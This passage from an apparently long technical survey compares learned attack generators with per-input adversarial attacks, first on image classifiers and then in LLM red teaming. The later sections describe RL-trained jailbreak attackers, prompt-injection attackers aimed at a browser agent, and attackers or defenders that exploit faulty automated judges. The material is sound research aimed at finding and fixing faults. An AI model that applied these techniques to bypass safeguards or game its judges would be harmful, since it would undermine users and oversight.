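| Jiang and colleagues | PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | 20 |
| Baytaş and Deb | Generator, random numbers | 94.2% | 57.5% | 20 |
| Baytaş and Deb | PGD | 87.3% | 45.9% | 20 |

On these figures, most of the learned attackers beat PGD. But a classifier can score well under a short attack because the attack is struggling to find its weaknesses. More results from Baytaş and Deb suggest that this happened to theirs:

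| Attack on the finished classifier | Trained against their generator | Trained against PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.0% | 49.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.5% | 45.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 20 steps | 41.2% | 47.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |
| AdvGAN generator trained on the classifier | 72.4% | 85.0% |

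The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy hardly changes after 20 steps, while the accuracy of the classifier trained against a generator keeps falling. Robustness should be judged by accuracy under the strongest attack, which is 45.3% for the PGD-trained classifier and 27.5% for the generator-trained one. Surprisingly, the generator-trained classifier also did worse against a new generator, as the last row shows.

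The results were better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Baytaş and Deb's classifier kept 38.3% accuracy under its worst gradient attack, compared with 22.4% for PGD training. The generator may account for only part of this gain. When they removed the term that brings the classifier's features back together, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD fell from 57.5% to 24.6%.

The evidence from Jiang and colleagues is stronger. The accuracy of their two-step design fell only about two points when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, and Carlini and Wagner's attack did less damage than PGD. They took the CIFAR-10 figures for PGD training from earlier work but trained the CIFAR-100 comparison classifier themselves. Under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-100, the two-step design had 29.8% accuracy, compared with 22.1% for PGD training. A training pass over CIFAR-10 with the two-step design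 took 805 seconds, about 40% less than with PGD training.

The gradient probably helps because it indicates where the current classifier is weak. A generator that receives only the image has to store that information in its weights, which go out of date each time the classifier changes. But using the gradient requires a backward pass through the classifier for every image. Such a generator is closer to a learned version of PGD than to the generators in earlier sections, which can attack without access to the target.

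The two image-only generators gave very different results, 44.3% for Wang and Yu and 0.01% for Jiang and colleagues. The difference between 10 and 20 steps of PGD is unlikely to explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues say that training without the gradient was very unstable, and Wang and Yu used extra generator steps and a gradient penalty to prevent such instability. These changes are the most likely explanation, but no experiment tests them one at a time.

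Wang and Yu's lead over PGD training is also uncertain. On handwritten digits, their classifier kept 87.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 92.9% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers they trained with four other generators had robust accuracy between 33.4% and 37.7%, below the 41.2% from PGD training. Their main classifier's accuracy was also 28.5 points lower under ten-step PGD than under a single-step attack, so a longer attack might have lowered it further.

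Those four generators also show that a stronger attack on a frozen target isn't necessarily better for training a robust classifier. Against a frozen, undefended classifier, the strongest generator reduced accuracy to 6.1% and the weakest to 45.3%. Yet alternating training with the strongest produced a classifier with 33.4% robust accuracy, compared with 35.2% for the weakest. In alternating training, how quickly a generator adapts may matter more than how strong it eventually becomes.

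A network can also help with adversarial training without producing the perturbations itself. *Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) keeps PGD as the attacker and uses a GAN to supply extra training images. Liu and Hsieh had noticed that PGD training makes a classifier robust around its training images but much less so around new ones. Adding generated images raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. In *LAS-AT* (2022), a second network learns to choose the attack's settings for each image as the classifier becomes more robust. The paper reports better results than with hand-chosen settings on three image datasets.

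### Alternation as a way to attack

An attacker can also use alternating training to fool a classifier that is out of reach. Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, assume that the attacker can't query the target but knows what family of classifiers it belongs to, such as a particular architecture. The attacker trains a generator and a surrogate from that family against each other:

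max over θ, min over w: average of L(f_w(G(x; θ)), y) + λ · L(f_w(x), y)

The surrogate learns to resist the generator's attacks, while the real target never changes. This should reduce the generator's overfitting to the surrogate, which makes attacks transfer badly. When the generator exploits a quirk of the surrogate, retraining removes it, so the generator has to exploit weaknesses that are harder to remove.

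In the threshold example, such a generator's best strategy is to move both classes as far as possible towards each other, A to −0.2 and B to −0.8. This fools the classifiers with thresholds at 0 and −1.1, even if the generator trained against neither, but not the one at −0.5. With a budget of 1.5, the generator could move both classes to −0.5, and no classifier could tell them apart.

Bose and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this game has an equilibrium at which the generator's attacks are the best possible against the classifier in the family that is hardest to fool. But if the family contains a robust classifier, as it does in the threshold example with a budget of 1.2, even the best attack fails against it.

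The proof also requires that the average of any two classifiers in the family is in the family too. This holds for linear classifiers with fixed features and for the set of all possible classifiers, but not for neural networks of a given architecture. It is an open question whether gradient training would reach the equilibrium with neural networks, and the cycling described above is one way it could fail.

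In experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the method improved on earlier attacks by an average of 29.9% against undefended classifiers and 47.2% against robust ones. These gains are relative, so an increase in success rate from 10% to 14.7% would count as 47%. Bose and colleagues found that the surrogate also had to train on clean images for the attack to work best. Otherwise the generator would train against classifiers unlike any a developer would deploy.

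## Is a trained generator a stronger attack than optimising each input?

A perfect per-input search is at least as strong as any generator, because it could find any perturbation the generator produces. Real searches are imperfect, and generators have sometimes beaten PGD. But per-input attacks have produced most of the best results against well-defended classifiers. The generator's clearest advantage is speed on large numbers of inputs.

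### One network for many searches

Attacking 10,000 images with PGD means solving 10,000 similar optimisation problems from scratch. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes how one model can instead learn to predict the solutions. A generator does this for attacks, so the computation used to train it is amortised, or spread, over every input it later attacks. In an example from image modelling, a trained network handled a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

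Amos calls a model fully amortised if it no longer uses the objective once it is trained, and semi-amortised if it still does. Most attack generators are fully amortised, which is why they need no access to the target after training. TREMBA is semi-amortised because it starts from a pretrained generator's output and then searches by querying the target.

According to Amos, fully amortised models tend to work best when the solutions are predictable and contain hundreds or thousands of values. Attacks on photographs are harder to amortise because a perturbation for a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the best perturbation may differ completely between two similar images if one is easier to push towards "gibbon" and the other towards "bear".

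The amortisation gap is the amount by which the shared network falls short of the best solution for a particular input. For an untargeted attack it is

gap(x) = max over δ within ε of L(f(x + δ), y) − L(f(x + G(x; θ)), y)

The gap can't be negative as long as the generator stays within the budget, because G(x; θ) is then one of the perturbations δ that the maximum is taken over.

A generator can be weaker than a per-input search, as the one-number classifier from the previous section shows. Class A is at 1, class B is at −2, and the threshold is at −0.5. With a budget of 1.6, a per-input search can move A down to −0.6 and B up to −0.4, so the classifier gets both wrong. A generator that adds the same shift to every input can fool the classifier on only one of them, because the shift that moves A across the threshold moves B further from it. A generator whose shift depends on the input could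 learn both shifts and match the per-input search.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured such gaps in variational autoencoders, where a network called the encoder describes each image by a probability distribution over a short code. They compared the encoder's distribution with one optimised for each image separately. The amortisation gap between the two made up 48% of the encoder's total error on handwritten digits, 58% on pictures of clothing and 72% on a simplified CIFAR-10. The rest came from using too simple a kind of distribution. With a larger encoder, the gap was 17% smaller on digits and 27% smaller on clothing. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) also describes the amortisation gap as often the larger part of the error. These percentages don't carry over to attacks, but they make it likely that a generator's gap grows as the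 images become more complex.

Even an exact search can miss an adversarial example if it maximises the wrong loss. Suppose that at one point within the budget the classifier gives the true class 45% and a rival 46%, and at another it gives the true class 30% and seven rivals 10% each. Cross-entropy is higher at the second point, even though the classifier is still right there. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the logit margin loss avoids this problem, because if an adversarial example exists, the loss always reaches its best value at one.

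### How a real search can lose

PGD follows the gradient from its starting point, so it can stop where every small step lowers the loss, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere within the perturbation budget. It can also start where there is no gradient to follow.

The overconfident version of the two-input target, with margin 200x₁ − 100x₂, shows how a generator can then do better. At (1, 0.5) the margin is 150 and the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, so PGD started from the clean input never moves. Suppose a generator trains on this input and on (0.5, 0.9), where the margin is only 10. The second input provides a small gradient, which trains the generator to lower x₁ and raise x₂. Once both shifts are close to their limit of 0.6, applying them to (1, 0.5) reduces the margin there to about −30. Sharing weights across inputs causes the amortisation gap, but here it also lets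 the generator succeed on an input that gave it no training signal.

A better search would also succeed here. PGD on the logit margin finds an adversarial example immediately. Even with cross-entropy, about 30% of random starting points within the budget have a small enough margin to give a usable gradient, so a few restarts would probably be enough.

Croce and Hein blame PGD's failures on its fixed step size and on cross-entropy. Their Auto-PGD starts with large steps. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. They also propose a loss that divides the logit margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss. The table gives average accuracy under attack on 43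 classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The PGD column uses the version of PGD that most often did best.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Rescaled margin | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing both the loss and the step rule lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. A generator could therefore beat basic PGD by several points on a typical defended classifier and still be no better than a good per-input attack.

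### The MNIST challenge

The best-known case of a generator beating per-image optimisation is an attack on a robust classifier of MNIST handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues trained the classifier with PGD adversarial training and invited other researchers to attack it by changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Xiao and colleagues' generator, AdvGAN, reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD and 91.69% for an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner.

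There were in fact two classifiers with the same design but different weights. Xiao and colleagues' white-box result is for the public one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, kept the weights of the other secret until October 2017, then ran a leaderboard of white-box attacks on it until 2022. The later results are therefore for a close relative of the classifier that AdvGAN attacked:

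| Attack | Accuracy, public model | Accuracy, secret model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 95.23% | 96.36% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 93.66% | 92.52% |
| PGD with 50 random restarts | – | 89.62% |
| Per-image optimisation | 91.69% | – |
| AdvGAN, with the weights | 88.93% | – |
| AdvGAN, without the weights | – | 92.76% |
| Square Attack (2020) | – | 88.25% |
| Best entry (2021) | – | 88.00% |

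Restarting PGD lowered the secret model's accuracy by a further 2.9 points, so a single run had been missing some adversarial examples that PGD could find. The same weakness probably explains most of AdvGAN's 4.7-point lead over PGD on the public model. AdvGAN's 88.93% on the public model and the 89.62% for PGD with restarts on the secret model are too close to rank, because the standard attacks' results differ by about a point between the two models.

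By May 2018 a gradient attack that chose the best wrong class for each digit had reached 88.85%, and entries over the next three years improved on that by less than a point. These results show that later per-input attacks can match AdvGAN's result without a generator, but they don't prove that those attacks are stronger, since the two models differ. AdvGAN's result is still impressive because it takes a single forward pass, while the restarted PGD took 5,000 steps per digit.

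AdvGAN also ranked first among the attacks made while the weights were secret. It reduced the robust network's accuracy to 92.76%, compared with 93.54% for PGD run on three independently trained copies of the network. This was almost as strong as a single PGD run with the actual weights.

### Defended classifiers and an unaware attacker

Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial training against an attacker who is unaware of the defence and trains the generator on the undefended network. The table gives the range of success rates across the three defences.

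| Network | FGSM | Per-image optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 5.6–8.0% |
| Digits, model B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 5.8–7.2% |
| Digits, model C | 1.6–2.7% | 1.9–3.0% | 12.6–18.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 14.3–29.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 13.9–20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The exception was model B with PGD-style training, where FGSM succeeded 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%.

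However, the comparison favours the generator. The optimisation attack searches for a small change that just crosses the undefended network's boundary, but retraining moves that boundary. It would have been fairer to let this attack use the full perturbation budget. Some of the CIFAR-10 successes may also be images that the defended network misclassifies without any attack. PGD-style training is usually the strongest of the three defences, yet all three attacks had their highest success rates against it. Counting errors on clean images as successes could explain this, because the PGD-trained network is less accurate on those images.

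A more direct test gives the opposite ranking. Baytaş and Deb's PGD-hardened classifier, described in the previous section, kept 85.0% accuracy against an AdvGAN generator trained on it but only 45.3% against 100 steps of PGD. The generator was trained using the defended network's gradients, yet it failed on most of the images that PGD could change. This is the clearest available sign of a large amortisation gap, although a better-trained generator might have narrowed it.

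### Speed and the break-even point

Xiao and colleagues report that AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for per-image optimisation. Their table omits PGD, which is the more useful comparison. At FGSM's speed, 40 steps of PGD would take about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 images, so the generator would be a few hundred times faster than PGD, compared with about a million times faster than the per-image optimisation in the table.

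Poursaeed and colleagues report that their generator takes an average of 0.28 milliseconds per photograph on a Titan Xp graphics card, compared with several minutes for an optimisation attack. The 0.28-millisecond figure may be too low. On the same card, their generator for street scenes took 336 milliseconds per image, about 1,200 times as long, though the images had at most about ten times as many pixels. This difference could arise if the timer stopped before the graphics card had finished its work.

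None of these timings includes training. Baluja and Fischer trained each of their photograph generators for 6,400 steps with 20 images per step, which takes 128,000 forward and backward passes through the target. PGD needs one such pass per step, so the number of images at which the generator breaks even is 128,000 divided by the number of PGD steps per image:

| PGD steps per image | Images needed to break even |
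|---|---|
| 7 | 18,286 |
| 10 | 12,800 |
| 40 | 3,200 |
| 300 | 427 |
| 5,000 (100 steps, 50 restarts) | 26 |

*Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (Lindqvist, 2020) reports that Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for digits and 7 for CIFAR-10. The 2026 transfer benchmark uses 300 steps for targeted attacks. Baluja and Fischer's attack was targeted, so a few hundred images may be the fairest estimate for their generators.

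These numbers are too low because they exclude the generator's own computation, the extra forward pass on each clean image, and tuning. Baluja and Fischer ran grid searches to choose their settings, and each trial of 1,600 steps took another 32,000 passes. Four such trials take as much computation as the final training run. An attacker who wants several target classes also has to train a generator for each.

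### A measured comparison from 2026

In *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026) measured both the strength and total time of attacks on four detectors that classify a picture as real or AI-generated. They collected synthetic pictures from five image models and trained a separate attack network against a frozen detector for each of the 20 pairs of detector and image model. For comparison, they ran ordinary PGD and two iterative gradient attacks designed to transfer well, MIG and MuMoDIG.

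They measure recall, the share of synthetic pictures that the detector still identifies as synthetic, so lower recall means a stronger attack. Average recall without an attack was 90.36%.

| Test | Attack network | MIG | MuMoDIG | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector used to make the attack | 0.71% | 1.56% | 0.35% | 2.9% |
| Other detectors | 67.96% | 45.8% | 51.1% | – |
| Same detector, after JPEG compression | 32.15% | 0.46% | 2.78% | – |

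With access to the detector, all four attacks nearly eliminated detection, so the test is weak evidence of which is strongest. The per-input attacks also had to keep every pixel within 16/255 of its original value, while the attack network was penalised only for the average change. Its changes were about the same size on average as MuMoDIG's, but they could exceed 16/255 at individual pixels.

The attack network did worse after compression and on detectors it hadn't trained against. Compression alone reduced average recall to 55.07%, mostly because one detector almost stopped working on compressed images, but that affected all the attacks equally.

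The attack network also depends on the pictures it was trained on, whereas a per-input attack starts from scratch on each picture it attacks. In most cases the networks still worked on pictures from an image model they hadn't trained on. In the worst case that Awad and colleagues highlight, recall rose to 42.58%.

They define the break-even point as

training time ÷ (time per image for the per-input attack − time per image for the attack network)

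rounded up. The attack network took about 13 milliseconds per image whichever detector it was attacking. Training against the slowest detector to differentiate took about 9,600 seconds, and MIG needed 15.78 seconds per image there, so the network broke even after 608 images. On the fastest detector, MIG took 0.37 seconds and the break-even point was 7,956 images. Against MuMoDIG the range was 1,730 to 5,954. The calculation for Baluja and Fischer's generators gives numbers of the same order, even though it counts only passes through the target.

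### What a failed attack shows

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A generator that fools the target within the budget therefore shows that the target has a weakness on those images, however the generator found it. If the generator fails, the target may be robust, but the generator may also be weak or may have been trained on misleading gradients.

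Baluja and Fischer trained two weak generators, perturbation networks that almost never made the target output "volcano". Three networks that redrew the whole image succeeded on 87% to 91% of photographs with the same target, training settings and similarity penalty. Someone who had tried only the perturbation networks could have concluded that the target almost never mistakes other things for volcanoes.

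The other explanation is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the classifier's gradients are useless for finding them. Its causes include operations without a usable derivative, randomness in the classifier, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy. PGD adversarial training, which was among the nine and did not appear to mask its gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

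Masking stops a generator from learning for the same reason it stops PGD. Suppose the owner of the two-input target rounds every input to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it. Tiny changes to an input almost never change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and the generator's weights never change. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass but ignore it in the backward pass, so that the gradient (2, −1) reaches the generator again. This substitution is one of the techniques that broke the 2018 defences. For randomised classifiers, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

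*Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The check with no perturbation limit is especially useful for a generator, which could then replace every picture with the same one. The classifier would give them all the same label, so with ten equally common classes, an untargeted attack would succeed 90% of the time. If a generator can't reach 90% in this check, something is wrong with its training or its gradients, and its failure under a small limit is not evidence of the classifier's robustness.

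Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced the secret MNIST model's accuracy to 88.25%, lower than PGD did with 50 restarts. This is one sign that the model's gradients may be somewhat misleading, which would also help explain AdvGAN's lead over a single PGD run. *Obfuscated Gradients* tested the same defence only on CIFAR-10.

A classifier can have masked gradients without showing any of the five signs. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

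### What a robustness claim must withstand now

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that a developer could test a defence without having to tune the attacks. It combines four per-input attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the rescaled margin, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image and no gradients.

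AutoAttack's mix of attacks matters because Square Attack still works when gradient masking defeats the gradient attacks. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 classifiers. Croce and Hein propose it as "the minimal test for any new defense", not as the ultimate attack.

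A fixed suite can't anticipate every defence, so the standard also includes an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke a series of published defences this way. According to Lindqvist's summary of such work, customised attacks have defeated detectors, ensembles of classifiers and defences that combine many parts, often by concentrating on the most important part. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a report on a competition between attacks and defended models, also treats attacks designed against a specific model as the real test, because most others fail for trivial reasons such as masking.

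Lindqvist's own defence shows why a standard attack may not be enough to test robustness. It adds a decoy class for each real class and trains the classifier to accept both labels for the same image. An untargeted attack then tends to move an image from its class to the matching decoy, and the defence adds the two scores to recover the right answer. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifier correctly classified 86.2% of images altered by Carlini and Wagner's attack, while an undefended classifier correctly classified 84.3% of clean images. A generator trained on the separate scores would probably learn to reach the decoys too, so its failure would be weak evidence of robustness. An adaptive attacker would compute the loss from the combined scores, so that reaching a decoy no longer counted as progress.

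RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses both AutoAttack and adaptive attacks. According to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms, the project considers the two complementary and asks for the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. It especially welcomes adaptive tests where AutoAttack flags that its result may overstate a model's robustness.

AutoAttack doesn't include a trained generator, but a developer can add one. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it, so adding the generator can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it. Starting PGD from the generator's output and keeping the best point found would make the test stronger. The increase in loss would be a lower bound on the generator's amortisation gap for each image.

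## What changes when the generator writes text?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities and picks one token. Picking a token blocks the gradient from the target to the generator.

Suppose a generator gives "red" a probability of 60% and "blue" 40%, and always picks the likelier word. If a small change to θ moves these to 59% and 41%, the generator still writes "red", so the target's input and the loss stay the same. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is therefore zero until the two probabilities cross, when the output changes to "blue". Picking words at random in proportion to their probabilities doesn't help, because each sample is still one word or the other. MalGAN had the same problem when it rounded its outputs to 0 or 1.

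### Blending words, or learning from a reward

One remedy is to relax the choice. Inside the target, each token becomes a list of numbers called an embedding, and embeddings can be blended even though words can't. The attacker feeds the target a mixture, such as 60% of the embedding for "red" and 40% of the one for "blue", which changes smoothly with θ. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) gives the usual formula for the weights, the Gumbel-softmax:

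yᵢ = exp((uᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((uⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit for token i, gᵢ is random noise that imitates sampling, and τ is the temperature. If uᵢ + gᵢ is 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.25 gives 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%, which is close to selecting a single token. But the derivative of the top weight with respect to its own logit falls from 0.22 to 0.07, and at a temperature of 0.1 it is only 0.0005. Lowering the temperature therefore gives the attacker a more realistic input but a less usable gradient.

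*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes a "straight-through" version that uses the real word in the forward pass and the blend only in the backward pass. The attack on the rounding defence in the previous section worked similarly.

Relaxation needs white-box access. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) uses relaxation to learn a table of token probabilities, but first has to modify the target to accept probabilities instead of tokens. If the target also writes text, the tokens in its reply are discrete choices too, and the attacker has to relax them as well.

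The other remedy is to train on a reward with REINFORCE or a similar method, which needs no gradient from the target. *Meta-CoTGAN* (2020) describes both remedies for text generators that train against a discriminator, and uses the Gumbel-softmax. Rewards are more convenient for attacks on language models. A generator that is itself a language model already samples its output and can compute the probability of any text it writes, as REINFORCE requires. It also writes sensible sentences from the start, and some of these may already expose a fault, so it is more likely to find a first successful attack than a generator that starts with random pixels.

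### A frozen target and a frozen judge

Developers use such generators for red teaming, attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) introduced the method that later work followed, in which one language model writes a test prompt, the target replies, and a classifier scores the reply for harm. The method needs this classifier, or judge, because a prompt written from scratch has no original to compare it with and no correct label.

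| Part | Weights during training | What the attacker needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Change | Weights and gradients |
| Copy of the attacker from before this training | Frozen | Token probabilities |
| Target | Frozen | Replies |
| Judge | Frozen | A score for each reply |

The frozen copy supplies a penalty, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that keeps the attacker close to ordinary language.

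Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and used Gopher as the attacker too. A smaller model classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. Without further training, the attacker generated 500,000 questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. Training it on the successful questions and then on the classifier's score raised its success rate above 40% with the weakest KL penalty. With the strongest penalty, its questions were about as effective and varied as those written by paid human testers.

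Many later attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes several prompts for the same goal, and each prompt's reward r becomes an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group.

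In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, to attack a frozen GPT-4.1. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, training raised the attacker's single-message success rate from 33.0% to 79.5%. A version that could adapt over five turns reached 91.0% against GPT-4.1 and 82.0% to 88.5% against three models it hadn't trained on. Models whose safety training had been removed succeeded only 11.5% to 55.0% of the time, which suggests that a model needs more than a willingness to write attacks to write effective ones.

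### Attackers that developers train before release

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own attack generators. Both cover prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads while working for a user.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a browser agent. The attacker can send a draft to a simulator, read the agent's full reasoning and actions, and revise the attack several times before submitting it. This access is unusual because the attacker receives no gradients but has access to reasoning that outsiders can't see. It learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It gives no attack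 success rates from before or after this training.

In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker trained alongside varied defenders, which earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. GPT‑Red broke GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to help train GPT‑5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct injections.

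That last figure is less informative than it looks, because GPT‑5.6 had trained on attacks from the same attacker. A new attacker trained against a frozen GPT‑5.6 would be a harder test. OpenAI also reports that GPT‑5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark as its best production model from four months earlier, with no loss of ordinary capabilities.

### Repeating one successful pattern

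In the most successful run by Perez and colleagues, 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply. This repetition is the text equivalent of an image generator learning a single perturbation.

Maximising the average reward encourages the generator to repeat its highest-reward prompt. If three prompts earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the generator does best by writing the first one every time. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the generator to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, which here gives 45%, 40% and 15%.

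Another approach is to reward variety directly. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the diversity term from its reward, the attacker collapsed onto a very narrow set of prompts, some of which just repeated "would" and "you". In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model produce varied goals, each with its own test of success, then reward attacks that differ from earlier attempts. Making the choice of tokens more random seems to do little, since different words can express the same strategy. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two such methods, and one improved variety slightly while the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

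It is less clear whether a changing target prevents the collapse. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) compared an attacker trained against a frozen defender with one whose defender also learned. The attacker with the frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the other attacker used no single tactic in more than 30% of its attacks.

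But Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found a collapse with joint training as well. Tava measured how far apart the attacks for each goal were in an embedding space and divided by the distance before training. Three joint runs ended at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63, while their success rates rose. A follow-up, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared the two arrangements directly:

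| Attacker updates | Frozen defender | Defender also learning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 |
| 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 |

These figures suggest that a learning defender delays the collapse but does not prevent it. The delay is uncertain, because there was only one run of each kind and the two had already diverged before the defender's first update. The most likely cause of the narrowing is a reward that counts only success. In all 72 updates that Tava examined from the earlier runs, the successful attacks were closer together than the attacks as a whole, so each update favoured a narrower group.

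The attacker in Liu and colleagues' study also reasons privately before it writes. When they removed this reasoning, joint training produced the least varied attacks of all, less varied even than training against a frozen defender. Much of the variety they credit to training against a changing defender may therefore depend on the reasoning. Tava's defender took only about 12 optimiser steps per update, so a faster-learning defender might have kept the attacks more varied.

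### Fooling the judge instead of the target

The attacker's reward comes from the judge, so a reply that the judge wrongly marks as harmful earns the same reward as one that is harmful. Perez and colleagues warned about these false positives in 2022 and recommended checking flagged replies with other classifiers or people.

An attack can exploit these errors without learning anything. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand. An attack that samples 10,000 replies to a request will collect about ten false successes, even if every reply is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this implicit judge hacking. It calls the problem explicit judge hacking when the attack optimises the judge's score directly, which is a risk for a generator trained on that score.

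The paper reports human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had marked as harmful. The human labels matched the judge's verdict on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the other way round, but its description of the scores fits the counts. The sample depends on the attacks and models chosen, so these figures don't give a general error rate. On samples balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average, although such judges usually agree well with people on ordinary test sets.

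A success can also be real but irrelevant. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against a bank's guardrails, the filters around its language model. One of them reviewed 274 suspicious successes that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had credited, and found that none had achieved the attack's stated goal. Because the review covered only suspicious cases, it doesn't show how common the error is or that the attacker had learned to cause it.

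In another of their tasks, the attacker had to get a piece of personal data past a detector. The attacker could appear to succeed by leaving the data out, so the reward now gives no credit unless the data is present. They tried a specialised classifier as a second judge on the 274 misjudged cases, and it rejected 223. They haven't yet tested whether using this classifier during training produces a better attacker.

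If the defender is also being trained, it can exploit the judge too. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward when it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which might otherwise lead the judge to score the answer incorrectly. They also give the attacker's prompt no credit if it looks like an answer to the harmful request, since the attacker is meant to elicit that answer from the target.

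### Does training both sides together give a safer model?

Training a generator against a frozen target exposes the target's faults but doesn't fix them. To make the target safer, the developer has to train it on attacks, either from a fixed collection or from a generator that is still being trained.

Liu and colleagues compared these options in Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, the model receives a reward when the defender answers harmfully or refuses a harmless request, and as defender it receives the opposite reward. The harmless requests stop the defender from winning by refusing everything. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. Both training methods included the same extra training on ordinary conversation. The first four columns give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking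 requests that the model answered.

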